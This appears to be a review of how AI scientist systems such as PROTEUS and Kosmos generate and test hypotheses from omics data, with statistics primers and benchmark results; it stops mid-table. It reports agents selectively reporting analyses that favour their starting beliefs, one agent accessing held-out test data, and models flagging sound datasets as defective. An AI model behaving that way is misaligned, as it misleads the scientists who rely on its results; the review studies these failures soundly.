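# The reliability of AI systems that generate and test hypotheses from omics data

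## Omics data, statistical tests and language-model agents

An AI scientist is a system that proposes hypotheses and tests them with little or no human direction. In molecular biology, a user gives the system a table of measurements from, say, a hundred tumours. The system chooses what to look for, runs statistical tests and writes a biological explanation of the results. Two examples are PROTEUS, which works on cancer datasets, and the more general Kosmos. It is hard to establish how often their explanations are right, partly because language models run the analysis and partly because the data are difficult for human analysts too.

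### What omics data look like

Omics data are measurements of thousands of molecules of one kind in each sample. Genomics covers genes, transcriptomics covers transcripts (the RNA copies of a cell's active genes), proteomics covers proteins, and metabolomics covers small molecules such as sugars and amino acids. Multiomics data combine several kinds. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, an introduction by Rahnenführer, De Bin and colleagues (2023), puts the number of variables per subject at anywhere from several dozen to millions.

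The number of subjects is usually far smaller, because each one is a patient or an animal. For example, *Proteogenomics of clear cell renal cell carcinoma response to tyrosine kinase inhibitor* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examined tumours from 115 Chinese patients who had surgery and then took sunitinib, a drug that blocks signals tumours use to grow blood vessels. The data later became one of the ten inputs to PROTEUS.

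| What the laboratory measured | Tumours | Items found |
|---|---|---|
| Mutations in protein-coding DNA | 113 | 6,487 mutations |
| Transcripts | 94 | 12,276 active genes |
| Proteins | 115 | 12,310 proteins |
| Phosphosites (places on a protein where the cell attaches a phosphate group, often as a switch) | 66 | 37,055 phosphosites |

The protein data alone form a table of 115 rows and 12,310 columns, with many empty cells. Zhang and colleagues detected an average of 6,585 proteins per tumour and analysed the 7,451 that they found in more than a quarter of the tumours. The dataset also has clinical columns, such as tumour size, blood counts and survival time. The most important column for the study, response to the drug, divides the patients into 27 responders and 88 non-responders, so any claim about what distinguishes a responder rests on 27 people.

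### Tests on one pair of measurements

Much of the analysis of such a table involves testing whether two columns are associated. Correlation measures association on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means none. In the kidney study, the correlation between tumour size and an inflammation score was 0.21, which is weak.

To test whether a correlation of that size could arise by chance, an analyst starts from a null hypothesis, usually that no association exists. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. For tumour size and inflammation, the p-value was 0.02. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less.

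*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that a p-value is calculated by assuming the null hypothesis is true, so a value of 0.02 does not mean there is a 2% chance that the association is a fluke. The paper also stresses how much the phrase "every other assumption" covers. One of these assumptions is that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. An analyst who tries several versions of a test and reports the best one violates this assumption, and the reported p-value no longer means what it should.

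Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists, and it rises with the number of subjects. Rahnenführer and colleagues name inadequate sample size as an important reason why many results from high-dimensional studies fail to reproduce. Low power causes researchers to miss real effects. It also makes false results a larger share of those that pass the test, because real effects pass less often while non-existent ones still pass 5% of the time.

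Confounding occurs when a third factor influences two variables and so creates or distorts the link between them. It may have affected the kidney study's findings on aristolochic acid, a compound in some traditional herbal medicines that leaves a recognisable pattern of mutations. The 19 patients with this pattern went longer on sunitinib before their cancer progressed (p = 0.038). However, they also had smaller tumours, and patients with large tumours did worse in the study as a whole. Zhang and colleagues attributed the smaller tumours to the acid as well, with some support from cell cultures, in which the acid strengthened the drug's effect. The patient data alone do not show whether the acid or the tumour size explains the longer time to progression.

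Confounding can also come from the laboratory. If technicians process the responders' samples in one week and everyone else's in the next, a change of reagent between the two weeks can be mistaken for a biological difference. Statisticians call this a batch effect, and the standard protection is to assign samples to batches at random. Someone who downloads the data years later can't do this. Gentile, Morello and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence in Transcriptomics* that public databases often contain missing or incorrect annotations, which can hide the information needed to detect the problem.

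Two more methods are very common in cancer research. Survival analysis compares the time until death or progression between groups, including data from patients who were still alive at last contact. A Kaplan–Meier curve plots the share of a group still alive over time, the log-rank test compares two such curves, and Cox regression estimates how risk changes with a measurement such as a protein level. Gene-set enrichment analysis tests whether a known group of genes, such as those in one metabolic pathway, cluster near one end of a ranked list of all genes. It can detect many small shifts in the same direction. It also replaces a list of gene names with the name of a pathway, which researchers often use as the starting point for a biological explanation.

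### Thousands of tests at once

If none of the 7,451 proteins in the kidney study were related to sunitinib response, testing each at the 0.05 level would still produce about 373 significant results. This multiple testing problem arises in every omics dataset.

Zhang and colleagues found 270 proteins whose levels were associated with survival among the treated patients, and 630 in a separate group of 37 untreated patients. Because only 19 proteins were on both lists, they concluded that a protein's prognostic value depends heavily on whether the patient received the drug. That may be true, but an overlap of 19 is also roughly what one would expect if most of both lists were noise. Two lists of those lengths drawn at random from 7,451 proteins would share about 23, though the exact figure depends on how many proteins were candidates in both groups.

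The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With 10,000 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.000005. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it misses most real effects when samples are small. Omics researchers more often control the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings declared significant that are false. A list of 200 proteins with ten false ones is still useful to a laboratory that plans to follow up the best candidates.

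The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the usual way to do this. *Bon-EV*, a paper on a newer alternative, sets out the steps. Take *m* p-values and rank them from smallest to largest. Compare the p-value at rank *i* with the limit (*i*/*m*) × α, where α is the false discovery rate one is willing to accept. Find the largest rank at which the p-value is within its limit, and declare that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. A ten-gene example from *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?*, with α set at 0.05, begins like this:

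| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.095 | 0.025 | 0.005 |

The other five p-values are about 0.1 or higher, well above their limits. Without correction, four genes would count as significant. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps three of them and Bonferroni keeps two.

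An earlier kidney cancer study shows the procedure in use. Clark, Dhanasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Integrated Proteogenomic Characterization of Clear Cell Renal Cell Carcinoma*, reported 820 proteins that differed between tumours and normal tissue after a Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment at 0.05. At that rate one would expect up to about 41 of the 820 to be false, with no indication of which. (The figure is approximate, since Clark and colleagues also required at least a twofold difference, and the guarantee does not carry over exactly to a list that a second filter has shortened.)

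The guarantee requires valid p-values and holds when the tests are independent or positively correlated. A confounded link can have a p-value small enough to pass any correction, because the procedure accounts for chance but not for bias. The guarantee also requires the correct *m*. If an analyst runs ten versions of an analysis and corrects only for the tests in the last one, the actual false discovery rate may be far above 5%, and readers cannot tell this from the final table.

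### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

Exploratory analysis searches data for patterns without a fixed hypothesis. Confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis stated in advance, using a method also chosen in advance. As *Automating Exploratory Multiomics Research via Language Models* (Qu, Ding et al., 2025), the paper on PROTEUS, points out, omics research has become much more exploratory, with scientists collecting data for one purpose and then finding that the same data bear on many others. Exploration is legitimate, but it becomes a problem when researchers search the data for a pattern and then publish it with a p-value that assumes no search took place.

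If the 7,451 protein columns contained only random numbers, the smallest p-value among them would typically be around 0.0001. An analyst might notice this protein, hypothesize that it predicts response to sunitinib, and test the hypothesis on the same 115 patients. The p-value would again be around 0.0001. The test could not have failed, because the analyst chose the protein for its low p-value in the same data. In a new group of patients, the protein would have the usual 5% chance of reaching significance.

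A hypothesis must therefore be confirmed with data that played no part in forming it. These data can come from an external cohort (a separate group of patients or samples) or a new experiment. An analyst can also set aside part of the original dataset before looking at it, although with 27 responders that part would be small.

### From Adam to language-model agents

Attempts to automate scientific reasoning are older than omics. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces them to DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that worked out the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometry data. According to King, the first machine to make new discoveries through its own cycle of hypothesis and physical experiment was Adam, a robot that King's own group built and described in *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009).

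Adam studied "orphan" enzymes in yeast. Biologists believed the reactions of these enzymes occurred in yeast, but nobody knew which genes were responsible. Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism with about 1,200 genes and 800 small molecules. Each hypothesis stated that a particular gene encodes a particular enzyme. Adam could deduce from this that a strain without the gene should respond differently when certain nutrients are added. It then grew the strains, measured their growth and compared them.

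Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve hypotheses with no previous evidence passed at p < 0.05, and the researchers confirmed some of the conclusions by hand with purified proteins. Six others were already in the scientific literature but missing from the database that Adam used. These served as an accidental check on the method, and Adam's experiments detected five of them.

The one possible error was Adam's hypothesis that a gene named BCY1 encodes the enzyme glutaminase. The growth data supported it with a p-value below 0.0001, among the strongest results in the study. But biologists already knew that BCY1 makes a protein that regulates a signalling enzyme, and that function could explain the difference in growth even if BCY1 does not encode glutaminase. Adam probably measured a real difference but explained it wrongly. The researchers could see this because the hypothesis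 was a single explicit statement that they could compare with what was known about one gene.

Current systems rely on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text they are given. An agent is a language model that plans steps, runs code or tools, reads the results and chooses what to do next. Given the kidney data, an agent might compare responders with non-responders, find a group of immune proteins near the top of the list, run an enrichment analysis on them, change a setting after an error, rerun the analysis and then examine survival. Gentile and colleagues write that with earlier software, people decided which questions to ask and which methods to use, and were responsible for the outcome. An agent can take over choosing the questions and methods.

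Agents usually write their hypotheses in ordinary prose, which can express far more than Adam's format could, including explanations that involve several genes, proteins and cell types. But a computer could check Adam's hypotheses for consistency because they were sets of logical statements, and prose loses that check. King notes that prose may be ambiguous or incomplete, and that a hypothesis can be linguistically plausible and scientifically incoherent. In *Genesis*, a report on a successor to Adam, Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues (2024) see a close relation between hypothesis generation and hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce statements that do not follow from their training data. They suggest that such statements may be useful as hypotheses if a laboratory can test them. Adam had a robot to run its experiments, but a system that works only on existing data cannot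 run such tests itself.

An agent can explain a false result as fluently as a true one, and readers mostly do not see the choices of data, variables, models and thresholds behind its report. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about four scientific questions, including whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. Each agent fitted 100 models to the same data and picked one to report, at a cost of about $1.68. The reported results tended to favour the belief the agent had started with, yet 86% of the 160 reports passed a methodological review by another AI system. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, likewise found wide differences in effect sizes, p-values and conclusions when AI analysts tested a fixed hypothesis on a fixed dataset. In open-ended discovery the system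 also chooses the question, so there is no known answer to check the result against, and no agreed way yet to certify it by stating how often claims that pass the same procedure are wrong.

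## How the systems turn a dataset into hypotheses

*Unifying AI-assisted scientific discovery around exploration, hypothesis generation, and testing* (Hasib, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 papers and found that AI scientists typically explore data or literature, generate candidate hypotheses and then test them. People still supply the starting point, such as a dataset or a research goal, and many systems stop before testing. PROTEUS and Kosmos repeat the whole sequence many times in one run. They differ in how much freedom the language model has, which affects the errors they can make and how easily someone can find them.

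### PROTEUS

PROTEUS starts with the data files and a short description written by a person. For the sunitinib study, the description lists five files (proteins, phosphosites, transcripts, mutations and clinical data) and explains eight clinical columns, including tumour stage, smoking and survival time. The eight columns do not include tumour size, the possible confounder in the aristolochic acid finding, though stage partly reflects it.

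PROTEUS uses two graphs to organise its work. The relationship graph is fixed, and its nodes are kinds of things, such as proteins, transcripts, pathways, cell types and clinical features. An edge between two nodes means that PROTEUS can test that kind of relationship. Qu and colleagues list 22 kinds of relationship and 41 statistical tools for testing them. The conclusion graph grows during the run as PROTEUS adds results as edges between specific nodes, such as individual proteins. It serves as long-term memory, because a language model cannot take in thousands of results at once. Before a step, PROTEUS selects edges by their relevance, statistical significance and recency and adds them to the prompt, so weak or null results are less likely to influence what it does next.

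GPT-4o, a model from 2024, performs five roles, each with its own prompt. Qu and colleagues illustrate them with STAT3, a protein that switches genes on and off:

1. The Explorer picks two kinds of things to relate, such as proteins and clinical features. The first iteration examines this broad pair.
2. In later iterations, the Hypothesizer narrows the pair to something specific, here STAT3 and patient survival. Its prompt encourages the model to be "daring and creative" and to combine its own knowledge with the results so far.
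3. The Decomposer splits the question into at most five edges of the relationship graph. For STAT3, one edge runs from the protein to transcripts and another from transcripts to survival. The idea is that STAT3 may switch on a gene whose transcript level is related to survival.
4. The Validator chooses a tool and its settings for each edge. It could correlate STAT3 with transcripts, then run a Cox regression of survival on transcript levels. It gets up to three attempts per tool and may loosen the significance threshold between them.
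5. The Integrator reads the new results and writes up to three hypotheses. Its prompt asks for "multi-step, complex hypotheses" that connect the results to each other or to the model's biological knowledge.

Suppose the tests find that tumours with more STAT3 protein also have more of one gene's transcript, and that patients with more of this transcript die sooner. The Integrator could then write that STAT3 activates the gene and thereby shortens survival. The tests would support the two associations, but not the claim that STAT3 activates the gene. Tumours with more immune cells, for example, might have more of both the protein and the transcript.

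The tools that compare groups of patients let the Validator set a maximum p-value after correction for multiple testing. The survival tools accept only an uncorrected maximum. At a maximum of 0.05, about 929 of the 18,578 transcripts in PROTEUS's version of the kidney data would pass by chance alone. The tools' listed settings also include no way to adjust for a third variable, such as age.

Qu and colleagues ran PROTEUS on ten datasets, each from a different type of cancer and containing 88 to 435 samples. In each dataset, it followed 12 research directions and wrote three hypotheses for each direction, for a total of 360. The 36 hypotheses from each dataset came from at least 50 successful tool runs, and a single run can include thousands of tests.

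### Kosmos

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that writes its own analysis code. A scientist supplies a dataset of up to about five gigabytes and an objective in ordinary language. Kosmos then works in cycles for up to 12 hours, assigning up to ten tasks per cycle to agents that run in parallel. Data-analysis agents write and run code in notebooks, which store the code with its output, and literature agents find and read papers. In an average run, the agents carry out 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks, write 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers.

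Kosmos stores summaries of finished tasks in a shared record called the world model, which it uses to propose the next tasks. The world model has a similar role to PROTEUS's conclusion graph, but it can hold any kind of finding, including one from a paper. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four accounts of discoveries, in which every statement links to a notebook or a publication. A typical account contains 25 claims based on eight or nine agent runs. Together the accounts therefore draw on about 36 of roughly 200 agent runs at most, so the links don't show how many analyses Kosmos tried.

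One run used then-unpublished data from an experiment on brain cooling in mice. Researchers had activated neurons that regulate body temperature, putting the mice into a cool, torpor-like state that protected their brains from injury. The dataset listed levels of small molecules in the brains of 17 mice. Six were controls, six had cooled, and five had the same neurons activated but stayed warm because their housing was heated. The objective was to find metabolic changes that might explain the protection.

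Kosmos first checked the groups, put the measurements on a logarithmic scale and compared the groups. An enrichment analysis pointed to the metabolism of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. In the cooled brains, several nucleotide precursors had decreased and the finished nucleotides had increased. Cells can build nucleotides from scratch or use less energy by recycling old parts, which is called salvage. The pattern suggested salvage, and a literature agent found papers describing it as an energy-saving response to cold and lack of oxygen. To test the alternative, Kosmos correlated the finished nucleotides with the raw materials for building them from scratch. It found no strong correlations and concluded that the increase came from salvage.

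For the 15 leading metabolites, the calculated changes almost exactly matched the human analysis in size (R² = 0.998), and the human researchers had also suggested salvage. But as Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge, the data could not rule out new synthesis. The experiment measured how much of each molecule was present 30 minutes after the neurons were activated, not how fast any pathway was running. That amount depends on how fast the molecule is removed as well as how fast it is made. The study also had only 17 mice, so a standard test would miss a true correlation of 0.4 about two times out of three.

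Nothing in the code was wrong, and a reader who follows the link from the conclusion will find a correct calculation. The links make a claim easier to check, but they don't guarantee that it follows from the evidence. (Expert reviewers judged about four in five statements in a sample of Kosmos reports to be accurate.)

### Fixed tools or free code

PROTEUS can only run the 41 tools that its developers wrote, so a person can inspect them all once and know what every analysis will do. But it cannot do anything the tools do not cover. Qu and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting the model write code as well.

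Free code allows an agent to fit the method to the question, and also to invent methods that nobody has tested. In a run on type 2 diabetes, Kosmos devised a score to rank genetic variants by how well the data explained their effect:

score = probability that the variant is causal × (1 + agreement between data types + experimental evidence)

Mitchener and colleagues report that variants in the top group were 3.3 times as likely as those in the bottom group to have support from ChIP-seq, a laboratory method that finds where proteins bind to DNA. They take this to confirm that the ranking agrees with experiments. However, the score gives a variant an extra point for ChIP-seq support, so at least part of the difference comes from the scoring formula.

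OpenScientist (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) is an open-source system that combines the two approaches. It is built on the coding agent Claude Code. The agent writes Python freely but can also use "skills", prepared packages of guidance for particular kinds of analysis. By default, it runs ten iterations, and in each one it reviews its earlier findings, runs new analyses, reads PubMed abstracts and saves what it has found to a file.

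Prepared material can contain errors too. Roberts and colleagues found a skill that treated ratios between metabolites as a measure of how fast a pathway runs, a mistake similar to the one in the mouse-brain run. An error in a skill or a fixed tool can affect every analysis that uses it, but developers can correct it in one place. Errors in free code may occur only once, but someone has to read the notebook to find them.

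A system can also let the model combine small, fixed operations. *scPilot* (2026) does this for measurements of gene activity in individual cells. Each operation is a single verifiable action on the data, and the model must record every claim with its evidence.

### Literature during the search or afterwards

PROTEUS forms hypotheses without searching the literature. Qu and colleagues retrieve papers only to score the finished hypotheses, so those papers do not influence the hypotheses themselves. GPT-4o still draws on knowledge from its training, and the prompts encourage this.

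Kosmos, OpenScientist and ASCollab all consult papers while searching for hypotheses. This can steer an agent away from implausible ideas and help it interpret a result, but it also makes agreement with the literature weaker evidence for the final claim. In the mouse-brain run, the papers on salvage reinforced the hypothesis while Kosmos was still developing it, so they cannot serve as an independent check.

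The systems can also use published values in place of the correct ones for a study. Roberts and colleagues gave OpenScientist the original research plan and data on blood tests for Alzheimer's disease from 325 people. The aim was to predict which people had deposits of amyloid protein on a brain scan. In one of the early runs, OpenScientist took its cut-off for a positive scan from the literature instead of the study's own value of 18.41. The researchers corrected this by stating the cut-off in the prompt.

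### Agents that review each other

*Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, 2025) describes ASCollab, a system modelled on a scientific community. Its 16 agents are all based on GPT-4o but are assigned different expertise and research styles. They can find collaborators through a registry and read earlier work in a shared archive. The agents worked for 40 rounds on public data from kidney cancer, pancreatic cancer and a type of lymphoma.

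In every round, each agent submits a report with its code. Two other agents score the report on its support, soundness, significance and originality. A separate reviewing agent then compares related reports in groups of four. The top half enter the archive, where other agents can cite and build on them.

ASCollab's agents produced more varied reports than agents working alone. Liu and colleagues compared the 25 top-ranked reports from each. Almost half of the reports from agents working alone overlapped substantially, while ASCollab's contained no duplicates.

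The review has clear weaknesses as a filter for false findings. Reviewers can read the code but cannot run it, so they may miss a reported number that the code does not produce. They also use the same language model as the agents they review, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. Most importantly, acceptance is relative, so eight of the 16 reports in a round would enter the archive even if all 16 were false. Google's Co-Scientist, described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, also uses a tournament to improve hypotheses, but it starts from a research objective and earlier evidence rather than a data table.

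*CytoCoScientist* (Huo, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that uses review to decide whether a result counts as evidence for a conclusion. The system checks the prerequisites before an analysis and reviews the output afterwards. At intervals, a reviewer with a separate context examines the whole investigation. The system can also replace an outdated interpretation in its memory, whereas Qu and colleagues describe no step that removes an edge from PROTEUS's conclusion graph.

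Huo and colleagues tested it on five kinds of blood-derived data from patients with acute aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The system kept an association involving the gene SMAD3 and withdrew an unsupported claim about physical contacts within the chromosomes. The withdrawal is encouraging because an agent that never withdraws anything will build on its own mistakes, but we can't tell from one withdrawal how many other unsupported claims the system kept.

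### How much a person can intervene

PROTEUS needs no human input once it has started, and Kosmos does not let scientists intervene between cycles, but people may still shape the outcome. In a Kosmos run on Alzheimer's disease, researchers found the report written after 8 cycles more cohesive than the one written after 35. They wrote new titles and summaries based on the earlier report, and Kosmos then generated a final report from these and the results of all 35 cycles.

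Roberts and colleagues call OpenScientist semi-autonomous. After a run concentrated on one part of a question and neglected the rest, they added a "co-investigate" mode that lets a scientist give feedback during the analysis.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) gives the scientist a larger role. Between rounds, the scientist selects, edits or replaces the next hypothesis, and agents test it without supervision. The system saves every step so separate audit agents can trace a claim to its source, repeat an analysis or return to an earlier state. In one project, an audit showed that an agent had accessed the test data while developing a model. The researchers restored an earlier version, tightened the restrictions and repeated the work. A biologist also used the system to study gene regulation in CD4+ T cells, a type of immune cell.

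Scientists who steer the system can prevent wasted effort and catch mistakes that take expert knowledge to spot. But a scientist who picks the most promising lead from each round is also searching the data, so the final hypothesis still needs confirmation in new data.

At the cautious end, *BaseCamp* (2026) automates the processing of DNA sequencing data but, by design, generates no hypotheses and draws no scientific conclusions.

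| System | Analysis | Use of literature | Checks during the run | Human role after the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEUS | 41 fixed tools | Only to score finished hypotheses | Retries of individual tools | None |
| Kosmos | Free code | During the search | No separate reviewer described | None until the reports |
| ASCollab | Free code | During the search | Two reviewers, then a comparison of reports | None |
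| OpenScientist | Free code and skills | During the search | No separate reviewer described | Optional feedback |
| CytoCoScientist | Free code and skills | During the search | Checks before and after each analysis, plus periodic review | Not required |
| DiscoveryAgent | Free code | During the search | Review agent and audit agents | Chooses hypotheses between rounds, or leaves this to the system |

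These design choices matter even when the language model stays the same. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), a benchmark of hypotheses about biological and other mechanisms, compared two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, running identical models. Claude Code generally produced more accurate hypotheses. The best combination overall was Codex with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored 22.7 points below the reference answers on easy tasks and 32.1 points below on hard ones. A stronger model would probably avoid some of the mistakes that GPT-4o made in PROTEUS and ASCollab, but it would not add a missing setting to a statistical tool or stop an archive from accepting half of all submissions.

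### Where errors can enter

An error can enter at any of the following points, roughly in the order of a run:

1. Reading the data. In early runs on the Alzheimer's data, OpenScientist treated empty cells as zeros, so people who had no brain scan counted as having a negative one. It also counted duplicate records as separate observations.
2. Choosing the question. The wording of the objective affects which directions Kosmos pursues, and so does the way people prepare the data. Two runs with the same input may arrive at different discoveries.
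3. Running a test. OpenScientist compared brain cells from eight donors with a method that ignored which cells came from the same person. Cells from one donor resemble each other, so thousands of cells do not provide thousands of independent observations. OpenScientist noted the problem and checked whether the donors agreed, but did not suggest a more suitable model.
4. Repeating and selecting tests. OpenScientist does not correct for the number of tests across its iterations.
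5. Saving the result. Later tasks rely on summaries, and a caveat left out of a summary is unlikely to return. OpenScientist writes its final report from these saved findings without going back to the data.
6. Finding and reading papers. When OpenScientist looked for proteins that predict survival, it missed recent work on one of its top-ranked proteins because PubMed had not yet indexed the paper.
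7. Writing the explanation. The model joins separate results and fills the gaps with general knowledge. Mitchener and colleagues also found that Kosmos tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific importance.
8. Deciding which claims to pass on. A reviewing agent may approve a false report, and a scientist with limited time may choose the most striking one. Mitchener and colleagues know of no automated method that reliably judges whether a claim is accurate, new and important, so this last selection still depends on experts reading the reports.

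## Errors in a single analysis

Several of these errors can happen when an agent runs just one analysis, on a question that a person has chosen. They are easier to count here than in open-ended discovery, because researchers can build tasks with known answers. In its developers' 2024 tests, data-to-paper, a system that turns an annotated dataset into a complete research paper, carried out about 80 to 90% of simple studies without major errors. The share fell as the studies became more complex. Models have improved a great deal since, but the newest ones still mishandle many of the realistic problems that researchers now also hide in the data.

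### Three kinds of error

Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, built a benchmark from public datasets in eight areas of the life sciences and gave it to eight language models. Level 1 has 79 tasks that test whether an agent can tell if data are fit for analysis. Of these, 64 contain a planted defect, eight contain clean data and seven contain something unusual but harmless. Level 2 has 102 tasks in which the agent runs an analysis, and 78 of them contain a confounder, a badly suited tool setting or a statistical pitfall. The instructions do not reveal whether a problem is present. (A third level tests the writing of hypotheses.)

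An agent may treat contaminated data as sound. One level 1 task uses measurements of gene activity in individual blood cells. The laboratory captures each cell in a droplet and counts the RNA inside. But broken cells leak RNA into the surrounding liquid, and some of it ends up in other cells' droplets. A cell type with little RNA of its own may then appear to use a gene that is active only in other cell types. Huang and colleagues describe how an agent could miss the contamination, report the gene as a marker of that cell type and then propose that it drives the cells' behaviour, so that follow-up experiments would be based on a false lead.

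A tool can run normally with the wrong setting and give inaccurate results. In one level 2 task, the agent uses ChIP-seq data to find the parts of the genome that carry H3K27me3, a chemical tag on the proteins that DNA wraps around. This tag covers long stretches of DNA, but the software's default setting looks for narrow peaks, which suits proteins that bind at a single point. With this setting, the program finishes without an error message and produces a list of regions that looks complete. However, it breaks the long stretches into fragments and underestimates how much of the genome carries the tag. An agent that checks only whether the code ran will miss the mistake, because catching it requires knowing beforehand that the tag is broad.

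Some software tests whether a disease is linked to gene activity that a model predicts from people's genetic variants. Another trap is that this software can return a plausible result even when almost none of the variants in the prediction model match those in the dataset. AI models averaged 32.8 points out of 100 on this type of analysis, compared with 77.4 for locating disease-associated regions of the genome.

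An agent may also draw too strong a conclusion from a correct calculation. Some DISCERN tasks use ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, to judge how mutations affect a protein's stability. ESM-2 scores how plausible the altered sequence is, which is only a rough substitute for stability. In this dataset, laboratory measurements show that 17 mutations in the protein's interior make it more stable, but ESM-2 gives none of them a positive score. An agent could therefore calculate every score correctly but wrongly report that these mutations destabilise the protein.

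### Defects caught and sound data rejected

The models achieved a perfect score in 60.8% of level 1 evaluations and 34.2% of level 2 evaluations, where an evaluation is one model's attempt at one task. A perfect score at level 2 requires a correct result, recognition of the problem, a suitable method and a conclusion that reflects the limits of the analysis, so an agent can get a correct result and still lose points for a missing caveat. Average scores are therefore much higher than the share of perfect scores. The last two columns of the table show how well each model dealt with planted defects and with clean data at level 1.

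| Model | Level 1 score | Level 2 score | Planted defects | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.3 | 81.7 | 84 | 71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.1 | 78.9 | 79 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1 | 76.8 | 91 | 42 |
| Kimi K3 | 77.7 | 75.4 | 82 | 62 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.0 | 70.4 | 73 | 58 |
| GLM-5.3 | 83.5 | 65.5 | 87 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9 | 62.1 | 77 | 54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.4 | 36.0 | 46 | 25 |

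Every model scored lower on clean data than on defective data. The clean-data scores include partial credit, and the share of fully correct answers was even lower, with the models accepting clean data in only 19 of 64 evaluations. GPT-6 Astra, which handled defects best, accepted one of its eight clean datasets, while Claude Opus 5 accepted five. Part of Astra's success with defects may therefore come from a general tendency to report them.

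False alarms matter because most datasets scientists upload are probably usable. If ten datasets in a hundred had a serious defect, and an agent flagged all ten along with 70% of the sound ones, 63 of its 73 alarms would be false, and its user would soon learn to ignore them. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on only eight clean datasets.

An agent that responds to a false alarm by dropping a sample can also remove the biological variation it is supposed to study. In one DISCERN task, a blood sample from a COVID-19 patient looks very different from the others because the patient is severely ill, so the agent should keep it. In a study like the kidney cancer one, which had 27 responders, wrongly dropping two or three patients could change which proteins reach statistical significance.

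Good performance in one area is also a poor predictor of performance in another. GLM-5.3 scored 100 on checking protein data and 3.5 on analysing CRISPR screens, which switch off genes one at a time to find the ones cells need. When Huang and colleagues ranked the models separately in each of the eight areas, the rankings by quality of judgement changed considerably from area to area, while the rankings by amount of computation stayed nearly the same. A laboratory therefore can't rely on an overall score to choose a model for its own kind of data.

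### Problems that agents notice but do not act on

An agent that recognises a problem may still let it distort the result. The eight models attempted the 78 level 2 tasks with a hidden problem, for a total of 624 evaluations. They received full credit for recognising the problem in 425 evaluations, about two-thirds, but in 126 of those they received only half credit for the conclusion because it did not fully reflect the problem. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of this lapse (19.4%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro the highest (37.8%). Overall, a model both recognised the problem and stated a properly limited conclusion in at most 299 evaluations, fewer than half.

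The same gap appears in *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), an OpenAI benchmark of 129 problems in genomics and related fields. Each problem supplies a messy dataset, a short description of the experiment and a quantity to estimate, but no method. An agent has to make several decisions in a row, and a plausible but wrong choice at any of them leads to a wrong final number. Reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours. When Li and Ho published the benchmark in June 2026, the best standard model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 28.7% of the problems.

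Models often completed much of the work on the problems they failed. They typically detected a warning sign in the data, such as an odd pattern in a diagnostic check, but continued with an analysis that the sign should have ruled out. Li and Ho also found that stronger models detected only slightly more than weaker ones but were better at using what they detected to make a correction or choose a different model of the data.

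One external reviewer quoted in OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) attributes most of the failures to discrepancies in the data, such as swapped ancestry labels, and says that agents "aren't cautious enough about data issues". This seems to contradict the DISCERN result, in which agents rejected sound data. The tasks may explain the difference. An agent looking for faults, as in the Level 1 quality check in DISCERN, tends to find some, while an agent trying to produce a number, as in GeneBench-Pro, tends to continue despite them. If so, a system such as Kosmos, which has to produce discoveries, is more likely to use faulty data than to reject sound data.

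P-Bench specifically evaluates the choice of statistical test. Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-R1*, assembled its 425 tasks from published economics and biology papers and from biostatistics teaching materials. The agent receives a hypothesis and a dataset, chooses a test, calculates a p-value and decides whether the result is significant at 0.05. In one task, the agent tests whether tumours with more mutations also have a higher proportion of cancer cells in the sample. GPT-5.4 identified a few tumours with extreme values but still fitted a straight line, and these outliers produced a highly significant association. With a rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, the association is not significant.

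Miao, Mu and colleagues score each answer in two ways. The looser score requires only the right decision about significance. The stricter one also requires a p-value close to that of the reference analysis. To compare p-values, they convert each one to a position on the standard normal curve,

z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, and they accept a difference of less than 0.5. If the reference p-value is 0.03, for example, an agent can report anything from about 0.008 to 0.05. The results below are the average percentages of correct answers per attempt. The hard tasks need careful choice and checking of the model or have damaged data.

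| Model | Easy: right decision | Easy: p-value also close | Hard: right decision | Hard: p-value also close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
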